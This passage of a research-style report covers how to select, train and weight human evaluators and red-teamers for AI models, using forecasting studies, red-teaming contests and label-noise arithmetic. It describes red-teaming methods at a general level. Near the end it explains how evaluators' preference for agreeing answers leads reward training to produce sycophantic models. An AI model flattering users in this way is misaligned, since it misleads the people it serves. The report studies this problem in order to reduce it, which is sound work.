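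It is less clear what the training changed. In the fourth year, trained people could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used for a forecast. The most accurate forecasts were those that relied on comparison classes, such as how often leaders in similar trouble have lost office within a year. Principles about politics, such as considering what powerful people want, had no clear benefit. However, people may use comparison classes mainly on questions where a good one is easy to find.

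Trained people also returned to their questions more often, making 4.3 forecasts per question in the third year, compared with 1.9 for untrained people. In two of the four years, this extra attention statistically accounted for part of the training's benefit. Evaluators of AI answers might benefit in the same way from training that made them look at each answer again.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether training helped people with higher scores on reasoning tests more or less than it helped others. After the first year they found no significant difference. This supports the assumption that a manager can filter people, then train those who remain, and get most of the benefit of each.

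### How many questions does it take to spot talent?

Good forecasters can score worse than untrained people on a single question. One first-year question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, because such clashes had happened in roughly a fifth of earlier four-month periods, and gradually lowered their estimates. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as a yes. Trained teams scored 1.44, equivalent to having given the event a 15% chance. Untrained people working alone did better, scoring 1.31, equivalent to 19%.

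Luck affects forecasters' scores less when they answer many questions. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise anyone with enough time and money to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that will resolve within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%. Using data from the Good Judgment Project, they randomly split each person's questions into two sets averaging about 21 questions each. Accuracy on the two sets had a correlation of 0.74. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a set five times as large, or about 105 questions, would have a reliability of about 0.93.

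Forecasters' results are less stable from year to year. Their ranks correlated at only 0.37 between the project's second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. People may lose interest or get busier, and the kinds of question that suit them may change. So even a developer that picks evaluators with a long, reliable test should expect many of them to be less outstanding a year later.

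Atanasov and Himmelstein also examined traits and habits that a manager could use to choose forecasters before knowing who was right. Across the earlier studies they reviewed, the median correlation between accuracy and measures other than past accuracy was 0.20. The next table shows results from their own analysis of the Good Judgment Project, with plus and minus signs removed. The last column applies the selection formula, assuming a manager keeps the top 20% on each measure.

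| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| Closeness of first forecasts to the crowd's | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Making small revisions | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Making frequent revisions | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Political knowledge test | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Open-mindedness questionnaire | 0.10 | 0.14 |
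| Having an advanced degree | 0.01 | about 0 |
| Rating oneself an expert | 0.00 | 0 |

People's behaviour predicted their accuracy better than their descriptions of themselves did. People who called themselves conscientious were slightly less accurate than others. Reasoning tests have the advantage that a manager can give them before anyone has made a forecast. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that intelligence, tested beforehand, consistently predicted accuracy in two seasons of another tournament.

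The result for degrees is relevant to AI developers that recruit by credential, but it may not generalise to their work. Nearly everyone in the Good Judgment Project had a first degree, and the questions covered so many countries and subjects that no single qualification would have helped with most of them. A medical degree is surely more useful for judging medical answers.

Even in their own field, specialists don't always beat good generalists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament, some of them superforecasters and others experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

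### Can a short test replace a season of forecasts?

Few developers can wait nine months to choose their evaluators. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tried to save time by giving each person only the most informative tests. They first gave a set of tests to 170 people, a small sample for this method, to learn how hard each test was and how sharply it separated stronger from weaker people. A computer can use that information to estimate a candidate's skill after each test and choose the next one. Someone who has done well at completing number series might get a hard problem about updating a probability, since an easy test would reveal little.

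Merkle and colleagues found that scores on the selected tests were closely related to forecasting accuracy in a second group of more than 1,000 people. Their method assumes that a single number can describe each person's ability. They say this assumption is surely wrong, but argue that measuring several abilities separately could make each estimate noisier. If evaluators need to spot both factual errors and flattery, a single number could hide a serious weakness in one of these skills.

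*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* takes an hour and explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87. This is far above the correlation for reasoning tests in the table, partly because the test combines many tasks and includes some real forecasting questions. Full scores are therefore not available until those questions resolve. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as well as established superforecasters. But a third of the superforecasters scored below the top quarter, so accepting only the top quarter would have excluded them.

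An AI developer could build a similar test from a few reasoning tasks and a realistic sample of the work, but would need outcomes to check the test against. The forecasting researchers already had accurate records of who forecast well, and without them could not have learned which tasks were useful.

### Why were the superforecasters so good?

Selection may not explain all of the drop from 0.28 for ordinary trained teams to 0.19 for superforecasters, because superforecasters also worked with other top performers and had a flattering title to live up to. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and answered an average of 95 questions, compared with 61.

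About 40 of the 60 superforecasters had also been trained in the first year. The researchers took five people from each of the 12 groups in that year's experiment, and eight of those groups had received one of the two kinds of training. Mellers and colleagues don't say in the article what training the superforecasters had in the second year.

*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) found that the project's best forecasters were better at detecting patterns and more open-minded. But they had also received training and worked in stimulating teams, and they saw forecasting as a skill that takes deliberate practice.

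The project didn't test selection fairly, because it didn't leave some equally good people in ordinary teams for comparison. A rough calculation suggests that selection could account for most of the step. On a bell curve, the top 2% average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.4 between one season and the next, they should keep a lead of about 0.97 standard deviations. One standard deviation was about 0.085 points among the people in the training experiment, so the expected lead is about 0.08 points, compared with an actual step of 0.09.

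Mellers and colleagues argue that working together made the superforecasters even better, since their scores showed no sign of regression to the mean. They may be right, but three-quarters of the superforecasters had not been in a team the year before. Joining an ordinary team improved scores by 0.07 or 0.08 points in the second year, and a gain of that size could have hidden much of the expected decline.

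Given the same correlation, keeping the top half of forecasters after a full season of scores should improve the next season's average by about 0.32 standard deviations, and keeping the top fifth should improve it by about 0.56. An hour of training gained 0.3 to 0.6 without removing anyone. Keeping only the top 2% should gain more than the training did, but it excludes the other 98%. For a developer that needs many evaluators soon, the hour of training looks like the better first step, and the developer can record evaluators' scores in the meantime.

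### Teaching people how sure to be

The project's training covered several skills at once, but psychologists have also tried to teach probability calibration by itself. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions, in each of which they stated their confidence in 200 answers and then received detailed feedback. Their calibration improved a lot, but nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

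Feedback has to address the person's confidence. Benson and Önkal's *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* compared several kinds of feedback over four sessions of 55 forecasts. Telling people how well their stated probabilities matched what happened improved their calibration, in a single step between the second and third sessions. Telling them only the outcomes had very little effect. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the outcome doesn't show whether 60% or 90% would have been better. To learn that, they need to see the outcomes of many of their 70% forecasts together. This may also be why the untrained veterans in the Good Judgment Project hadn't improved.

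Months later, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 15 of the people they had trained a test of 500 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980) compares them with 12 untrained people and eight researchers who knew the literature on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves.

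| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Answers they called certain | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Share of those that were correct | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Response to difficulty (1 is ideal) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The researchers knew that people tend to be overconfident, but they overcorrected for it, and their calibration was no better than the untrained group's. As with Pulakos's raters, a warning about a common error worked less well than practice and feedback.

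The trained group was the best calibrated, but the last row suggests it learned less than this implies. The row compares how much people's confidence rose from hard to easy questions with how much their accuracy rose. If a person's accuracy rises by 20 points, a score of 0.30 means their confidence rises by only six. Trained people scored no better on this measure than untrained ones. They may have learned only to state lower probabilities in general, which worked because the test happened to be about as hard as their training. On a much easier test they would have been underconfident. This is a serious weakness for an AI developer that wants to send only doubtful cases to a specialist, because the evaluator's confidence has to distinguish easy answers from hard ones.

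Later results are also modest. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training slightly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, raise a more basic objection. They show that someone who gets no feedback on outcomes should expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose an evaluator reads 50 answers that all depend on whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, and gives each a 70% chance of being correct. Either all 50 are correct or none are, so the evaluator will look badly calibrated either way, even if 70% was a sensible estimate. Kadane and Lichtenstein conclude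 that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". A trainer can largely avoid this problem by testing people on unrelated cases.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

A manager can also keep everyone but give some people's judgements more weight. Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, does this for panels of experts who estimate unknown quantities, such as how many people a new virus will infect. The experts first answer questions from their field whose answers the analyst already knows. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, the model scores each expert on calibration and on how informative their answers are.

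In a common version, experts give three numbers for each quantity: one that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle estimate, and one that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. On 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true value below the range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. The analyst then works through three steps:

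1. Calculate the gap between the observed shares s and the expected shares p (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%) as the sum of s × ln(s/p).
2. Work out how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to show a gap at least this large by chance. This probability is the calibration score.
3. Multiply it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The result is the expert's weight, or zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cut-off.

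Suppose the true values fall inside and outside expert A's ranges exactly as often as expected, which gives A a calibration score of 1. Expert B gives narrower ranges, and four true values fall below them, six in each middle part and four above. A well-calibrated expert would do this badly only about 0.6% of the time, so B's calibration score is 0.006. Even if B's information score is twice A's, A gets about 99% of the weight. The model can therefore remove nearly all of an expert's influence without removing the expert from the panel.

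The model stops a confident expert with narrow, wrong ranges from dominating the result, and it weights experts by a rule the analyst announces in advance rather than by reputation. The project's results also suggest that weighting can help. Mellers and colleagues report that their best method for combining forecasts gave some people more weight than others, although it also favoured recent forecasts and pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 1.

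The weights can be unreliable when there are few test questions. Suppose two perfectly calibrated experts answer ten questions each. For the first, five true values fall in each middle part of the ranges and none fall outside, for a score of 0.55. For the second, two fall below the ranges, four and three fall in the middle parts, and one falls above, for a score of 0.31. If their answers are equally informative, the first expert gets nearly twice the weight by luck. When one person gets nearly all the weight, the panel loses the benefit of averaging several people's errors.

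For the same reason, an analyst can't judge the model by the weighted panel's score on the questions used to set the weights. The panel will look too good on those questions, just as people who pass a qualifying test look too good on that test. For a fair check, the analyst can set the weights on some of the test questions and compare the weighted panel with an equally weighted one on the others. But this can underrate the model, because holding back half of ten questions leaves only five to set the weights.

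The test questions must also require the same skill as the real ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite evidence that overconfidence on a political knowledge test, a related measure, correlated at only about 0.15 with the accuracy of later forecasts. An expert who recognises how much they don't know about the past may still be overconfident about the future.

### When nobody learns the answer

All of these methods require known answers to some of the questions, but many questions about AI output never get a definitive answer. For example, nobody will ever observe whether a reply was too flattering.

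Forecasters face a similar problem with distant events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody can build a track record of predicting when AI will match people in every area. It recommends tracking forecasters' accuracy on AI milestones six to 24 months away and giving more weight to those who do well. A record from another field may not be enough. The report describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and superforecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

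Researchers can also score people against the crowd instead of the truth. In the Good Judgment Project, people whose first forecasts were close to the consensus tended to be more accurate (the correlation of 0.52 in the earlier table). The method works if the crowd is roughly right on average, but it would give the worst score to the one evaluator in the earlier example who looked up the citations. Atanasov and Himmelstein acknowledge that such scores may miss accurate people with unusual views, and cite a study in which the scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones.

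Another score measures how much the crowd's accuracy falls when the analyst removes one person. If 19 forecasters rely on the same news report and the twentieth has a different source, removing the twentieth may reduce accuracy the most. This score would reward the one evaluator who checks citations, but it requires knowing the truth on at least some cases.

A developer could turn some unsettled judgements into forecasts. For example, it could ask evaluators for the probability that a panel of three doctors would call an answer harmful, and have the panel judge a random sample of the answers. The evaluators would get scores and feedback within days, and the developer could train them, select them or weight their answers as the forecasting researchers did. But the evaluators would learn to predict the panel, and one who noticed a danger that all three doctors had missed would get a worse score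 for reporting it.

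## Are red-teamers found or taught?

Red-teamers search for faults instead of rating answers, so one serious find can matter more than dozens of ordinary ones, such as rude replies. A red-teamer who reports a danger that a panel of doctors missed may have made the whole exercise worthwhile.

It also matters how many different faults the team finds together. Suppose a system has 100 faults and each of ten red-teamers finds 20 of them. If they search independently, the chance that all ten miss a particular fault is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so together they find about 89. If they all find the same 20, the team finds only 20. Individual scores are the same in both cases, so a manager who looks only at those can't tell which team is better.

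*Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) describes early research on people who inspect software for features that confuse users. One person found 20% to 50% of the problems, and five people together found 55% to 90%. Five independent searchers would have found about 67% to 97%, so these people's finds probably overlapped somewhat. In a follow-up study, three to five specialists found 74% to 87% of the problems, while five non-experts found 50%.

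Some serious faults turn up only after many people have tested a product. *Usability testing* (2010) describes tests of four websites in which the first five testers ran into only 35% of the problems. Problems that stopped people from buying what they wanted appeared only with the 13th and 15th testers.

Rating and searching therefore need different numbers of people. Five raters can be enough for a fairly reliable average score, as in the earlier example of creative drawings. But if only one person in 50 would notice a fault, a team of ten has an 18% chance of finding it and a team of 100 has an 87% chance. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026), which used panels of AI evaluators, found that a panel's score and the number of problems it discovers follow different curves as the panel grows. The paper suggests that people who disagreed about how many testers are enough were answering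 different questions.

### How training can narrow a search

Suppose a training course covers half the kinds of fault in the system. After the course, each red-teamer finds 40% of those faults, up from 20%, but looks less for the others and finds only 5% of them.

| | One person, before | One person, after | Team of ten, before | Team of ten, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults the course covers | 20% | 40% | 89% | 99% |
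| Other faults | 20% | 5% | 89% | 40% |
| All faults | 20% | 22.5% | 89% | 70% |

Each red-teamer now finds slightly more faults than before, but the team finds about 20 fewer because everyone was taught the same thing. If five people take this course and the other five take one that covers the other half of the faults, the team finds 1 − 0.6⁵ × 0.95⁵ = 94% of the faults, which is more than with no training.

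Shared habits can also make a search look more complete than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find risks doesn't mean the risks are low. Comparing two teams' lists is one way to estimate how many faults both missed. Suppose the first team finds 30 faults, the second finds 40, and ten are on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's faults, so if the teams searched independently, it probably found about a third of all the faults. That implies a total of about 120, with 60 still undiscovered. If both teams had taken the same course, 24 faults might be on both lists. The same calculation would then give a total of 50, with only four undiscovered, even if the true total was still 120.

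Adding more rounds may not help either. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) points out that repeating an exercise doesn't necessarily widen its coverage if the developer assembles the team the same way.

### An untrained crowd

Early red-teaming at Anthropic relied on people with almost no preparation. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues hired 324 American crowdworkers, nearly all from Amazon Mechanical Turk, to make language models say harmful things. The instructions suggested a few topics, asked people to be creative, and let them decide what counted as harmful.

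Roughly 50 people made about 80% of the crowd's 38,961 attempts. Because the number of attempts doesn't measure skill, Ganguli and colleagues also estimated each person's effectiveness, using another model to score how harmful the replies were. They found that some people were particularly effective. Part of the difference between people may come from effort, because Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, and some saved time by reusing one template and changing a word or two.

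Even this many attempts left gaps. Anthropic's own staff found successful kinds of attack that don't appear in the crowd's data. Nobody in the crowd tested whether the models would write harmful programs, although the models had been trained partly on code. Some people who asked about weapons or drugs may not have known enough chemistry to tell whether the answers were dangerous. The researchers paid the crowd at least $60,000, or about $1.50 an attempt, so the crowd's main advantage was the number of attempts they could afford.

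### Contests and bounties

An open contest can reveal talent that no employer would have known to look for. In September 2025 two security companies, HackerOne and Hack The Box, ran a ten-day contest with 11 red-teaming challenges. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report how many people got through it:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Registered | 504 |
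| Solved at least one challenge | 217 |
| Solved all 11 | 72 |

This selection by attrition took the organisers little effort, since they didn't have to interview or dismiss anyone. The 287 people who solved nothing may include some good red-teamers who never found time to start. The challenges resemble gold items, because the organisers knew there was something to find. People who are good at such puzzles may be less good at finding a fault that nobody suspects. But some teams solved the last challenge in a way the organisers hadn't planned, which suggests that contests can also reward originality.

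A contest can select red-teamers for more structured work. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 online qualifier that was open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tried, for example, to make a meal planner give harmful advice and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then drew a team from the 30 highest scorers for an in-person exercise, where they looked for risks in six set categories. Kennedy and colleagues say the team still had a broad range of backgrounds and disciplines.

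However, choosing the highest scorers can waste places on the team, because they may find the same faults. Suppose Ana finds faults 1 to 10, Ben finds 1 to 9 and Chloe finds 11 to 14. A manager who picks the two highest scorers gets Ana and Ben, who find 10 faults between them, whereas Ana and Chloe would find 14. It would be better to rank candidates by how many faults each adds to those the team has already found.

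A bounty programme pays outsiders for each valid find. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 such programmes for ordinary software in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* A programme with twice as many participants typically had about 2.1 times as many finds. Each person found only a limited number of bugs in any one programme, which fits the idea that people each have their own way of searching and soon run out of bugs they can find with it. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise managers to focus on recruiting newcomers rather than keeping people who have already done well.

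This pattern is almost the opposite of selection by attrition, in which the people who stay are supposed to be the most valuable. But it doesn't prove that recruiting more people produces more finds, because programmes with more bugs or better rewards may attract more people. A new AI model also gives experienced red-teamers a fresh system to search, which makes them more worth keeping.

Some open programmes screen applicants. For the exercise in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people, mostly through a public announcement. Applicants described their experience and answered open questions, and Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus graded them from 1 to 5 on effort, skill and ethics. Ethics matters more in red-teaming than in most rating work, since a red-teamer may find something others could misuse. As with Mercor's AI interviews, the grades would need to be checked against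 people's later work.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) suggests that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results of one large public contest.

### Inviting people who know the subject

Red-teamers can only report a dangerous chemistry answer if they recognise that it is dangerous, so developers invite specialists for some subjects. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024) that the company first works out what risks a new system might pose and then looks for people with suitable backgrounds. It prioritised fields including the natural sciences and cybersecurity for its language model GPT-4, while misleading pictures and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3.

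The specialists' instructions can cover what the system does, what safeguards it has, which risks to focus on and how to record findings. When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often leaves the specialists free to explore. For more structured tests, it may specify the subjects and kinds of misuse to consider. The instructions teach the specialists about the system, but they aren't deliberate training as defined earlier, because they don't include practice on known faults with feedback. OpenAI mostly relies on skills the specialists already have.

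Free exploration can uncover problems that a list of known risks might leave out. For example, red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering. OpenAI turns some findings into automatic tests, so people don't have to keep looking for the same fault. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of red-teaming is expensive, and that red-teamers will need more knowledge to judge answers as models become more capable.

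Specialist knowledge can also come from personal experience. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans look down on. Participants used their experience of discrimination to find ways to expose the same prejudice in language models. The study had no comparison group without this background, so it can't show how much the background helped.

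*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a larger project, did compare insiders with outsiders. It aimed to have members of a demographic group make half of the attempts to produce hateful or stereotyped output about that group, and outsiders the other half. Their success rates didn't differ significantly. Personal experience may still be useful, since two groups can succeed equally often but find different faults.

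Companies also assign red-teaming to people they already employ. The 17 people interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study in China, included engineers who did red-teaming and product managers responsible for it, as well as internal and outsourced red-teamers.

### Telling people where to look

Weidinger and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind wanted to stop red-teamers from concentrating on familiar or easy faults. They gave 225 people instructions that a computer had assembled from several parts: a safety rule to make the model break, how aggressive to be, a type of use such as looking up information, and sometimes a demographic group. The red-teamers chose the topic themselves. Varying the parts at random spread the attempts across the combinations the researchers wanted to test.

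The researchers then sorted the resulting conversations into 20 themes, along with Anthropic's data, data from a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and conversations that ordinary users had flagged as undesirable. The table shows the share of each collection that fell into each of five themes.

| Theme | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
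| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Personal and financial data | 3% | 13% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |

The structured instructions clearly steered people, but they didn't broaden the search overall, since the three most common themes account for 56% of the STAR conversations, compared with 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. Weidinger and colleagues argue, more modestly, that open-ended instructions don't guarantee broader coverage and that structured ones let a developer choose where to concentrate.

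In the last row, nearly a third of the conversations that users flagged were about advice and recommendations, compared with less than 1% of the red-teaming conversations. Users may flag an answer for being unhelpful, so these conversations weren't necessarily dangerous, and differences in writing style may have affected the sorting. Still, red-teamers in all three exercises seem to look for different faults from those that ordinary users meet.

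The three exercises also used different people, models and aims, so comparing them isn't a controlled experiment. The researchers say future work should vary the methods systematically. They warn that rigid instructions may keep experts from using their expertise, and suggest giving experts those instructions as starting points instead.

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of instructions, but with a language model rather than a person as the red-teamer. They took five sets of instructions from exercises with people and rewrote them into 45 versions, which varied in the risk they named and how precisely they named it. The model made 22,500 attempts against five other models. It succeeded more often with the broadest and the most specific descriptions of the risk than with those in between. It also succeeded more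 often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined harm.

This resembles the civility experiments, in which practice on a few posts helped crowdworkers more than a long codebook did. But the evidence on examples and definitions is weak, because Feffer and colleagues compared five original texts that also differed in many other ways, instead of deliberately adding or removing examples and definitions. People may also respond differently from a model, and a higher success rate can mean finding the same fault more often.

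### The missing trial

No randomised trial appears to have compared trained human red-teamers with untrained ones, or training with selection. The earlier trials with scientific reviewers and with question writers come fairly close, but neither measured how many different faults a team found.

A suitable trial would assign whole teams at random, because training could improve every member and still make the team worse. In some teams, all members could take the same course; in others, each member could take a different one; and the rest could have no training. Each team would search the same system for the same number of hours, and the researchers would count the distinct faults it found and note how serious they were. Planted faults would make scoring easier, but the system should also have some that the researchers don't know about, since a course could easily teach people to find the planted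 ones.

### Did the attempt cause harm?

A trial, contest or bounty also needs someone to decide which attempts succeeded, which is much harder when the task is to make a model say something harmful than when it is to make the model reveal a password.

In Ganguli and colleagues' project, three reviewers judged each of 1,000 red-team attempts. Agreement among the reviewers and the red-teamer, measured by kappa, was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. Among the reviewers alone, kappa for success or failure was 0.55, so the red-teamers evidently saw their own success somewhat differently from outsiders. Agreement in STAR was similar, with an alpha of 0.50 on a four-point scale and 0.47 with two categories.

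Talented red-teamers are harder to identify when judges often disagree about which attempts succeeded. Suppose one red-teamer succeeds in ten of 100 attempts and another in 20. A judge who recognises 80% of successes and wrongly counts 10% of failures as successes will credit them with 17 and 24. The second red-teamer's success rate is double the first's but will appear only about 40% higher.

Clearer instructions could settle some of these disagreements. STAR's annotators differed over whether a harmful stereotype counts if it appears in a story, and whether a model is to blame when a red-teamer has tricked it. A developer can set a policy on both questions and teach it to annotators.

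Other disagreements depended on who was judging. Members of the group under attack said the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, while outsiders said it had in 41%. The difference wasn't significant for stereotypes. When two annotators disagreed widely, a third read both explanations and added a judgement, and the researchers kept all three instead of discarding the outlier.

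### Strain and support

Red-teamers have to imagine what a violent or racist user would want and then write it themselves. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that this carries different risks from reading such material, as content moderators do. It cites an experiment in which people gave apparent electric shocks to a character in virtual reality. Participants showed signs of stress although they knew the character wasn't real. They showed less stress when it communicated only by text, but still some. Red-teamers have reported guilt, nightmares, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. These reports show that the work can hurt people, but they don't establish how often this happens.

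Ganguli and colleagues found much less distress. On a scale from 0 to 4, reviewers averaged 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive, and some said the work was fun. But the 49 responses came from only 15 people, who had reviewed attempts rather than made them. People received the optional survey after completing ten tasks, so it would have missed anyone who found the work unbearable and quit earlier.

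Participants in Kim and colleagues' study reported that the work caused stress and negative thoughts about their own group, but also gave them a greater sense of agency from protecting others. The researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed certain symptoms of trauma and told them about counselling. Such screening protects people, but it may also exclude some who know the harm best.

Ganguli and colleagues warned people about the content, encouraged breaks and let them choose topics they could tolerate. They paid reviewers by the hour and gave them a group chat and a way to preview and skip conversations. OpenAI's account recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) also recommends monitoring people's mood. Red-teamers who aren't full-time employees can find it harder to get support, because they may have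 no health benefits and confidentiality rules can stop them from talking publicly about the work.

Letting red-teamers avoid topics can leave those topics undertested. Attempts involving child abuse, self-harm and human trafficking were among the less common in Ganguli and colleagues' sample, perhaps partly because red-teamers could choose other topics. A developer that needs to test these topics can look for specialists who volunteer for them and have support in place.

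*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* notes how little research exists on the psychological effects of the work. Even less is known about how those effects change who stays. Strain might drive out people who are easily upset, or those whose vivid imagination makes them good at the job. If one of ten independent red-teamers leaves, the team's expected coverage drops only from 89% to 87%. But if that person was the only one who would have looked for a certain kind of harm, the team may stop finding it.

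## How do evaluators' errors and disagreements reach the model?

A developer may never record a harm that no red-teamer looks for, but it does record evaluators' ratings, including the wrong ones, and trains its systems on all of them. The damage from a wrong rating depends mostly on whether other evaluators make the same mistake.

### What a better evaluator is worth

Suppose a share p of careful people would prefer answer A to answer B, and evaluators flip a share ε of their choices at random, perhaps by misreading or clicking the wrong button. The recorded share for A is then

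(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 0.5)

so A's lead over an even split shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its true size. If 60% of careful people prefer A and evaluators flip 20% of their choices, 56% of the recorded choices favour A, and a lead of 10 points becomes one of 6.

The random variation in a share falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to measure the smaller lead just as reliably.

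| Choices flipped | Signal left | Labels needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 |

Cutting the error rate from 30% to 20% therefore has the same effect as collecting 2.25 times as many labels. A developer planning to buy 100,000 labels at $1 each would need only about 44,000, and could spend up to $56,000 on finding or teaching better evaluators. Cutting the error rate again, from 20% to 10%, has the same effect as collecting 1.8 times as many labels.

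The same formula gives a different view of the two invented programmes described at the start. In the next table, an evaluator who never makes a mistake has a value of 1, and all evaluators rate the same number of answers.

| | Evaluators | Accuracy | Value of one person's labels | Value of the group's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recruits | 100 | 70% | 0.16 | 16 |
| After testing and dropping | 25 | 82% | 0.41 | 10 |
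| After teaching | 92 | 80% | 0.36 | 33 |

The filtered group produces better labels but so few of them that the developer learns less than it would have from the original crowd. Filtering can still be the better choice if the remaining 25 take over the work of those who left, because developers usually pay per label rather than per person. But a manager who drops evaluators for random errors and doesn't replace their labels loses useful information. And if the remaining evaluators' true accuracy is only 76%, as the earlier correction for luck suggested, each person's labels are worth 0.27, less than a trained person's.

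Random errors also shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores without changing their order. If evaluators flip 20% of their choices at random, an answer that is really two points ahead wins about 73% of the recorded comparisons instead of 88%, so the reward model puts it only about one point ahead.

### Errors that evaluators share

Extra labels don't correct a bias that evaluators share. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one agrees with the user's opinion, and evaluators pick that one 60% of the time. A million labels will measure the 60% very precisely, and the reward model will score agreeing answers about 0.4 points too high, since ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

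Training can turn this mild preference into a strong habit. In a common set-up, training multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(k × reward), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The harder the developer trains the model, the larger k is. If agreeing with the user earns an answer an extra 0.41 points of reward, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by 1.5^k. If 30% of the model's answers initially agreed with the user, the share rises to 39% when k is 1, 76% when k is 5 and 96% when k is 10. Random errors can't grow this way because no feature of the answers predicts them.

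Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia's *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how biased comparisons lead to a biased reward and then to a more sycophantic model. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.) According to a summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the direction of change depends mainly on whether the untrained model's agreeing answers get a higher average reward than its other answers. Evaluators do seem to have this bias, since an earlier analysis of real preference data, also described in the summary, found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views.

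If most evaluators prefer flattering answers, a filter that checks evaluators against the majority will keep those who share that preference. Gold items in which the flattering answer is the worse one would expose the bias, but somebody has to suspect it before writing them. A manager could then use these items to select people who resist flattery or to teach the others.

### Experiments with damaged labels

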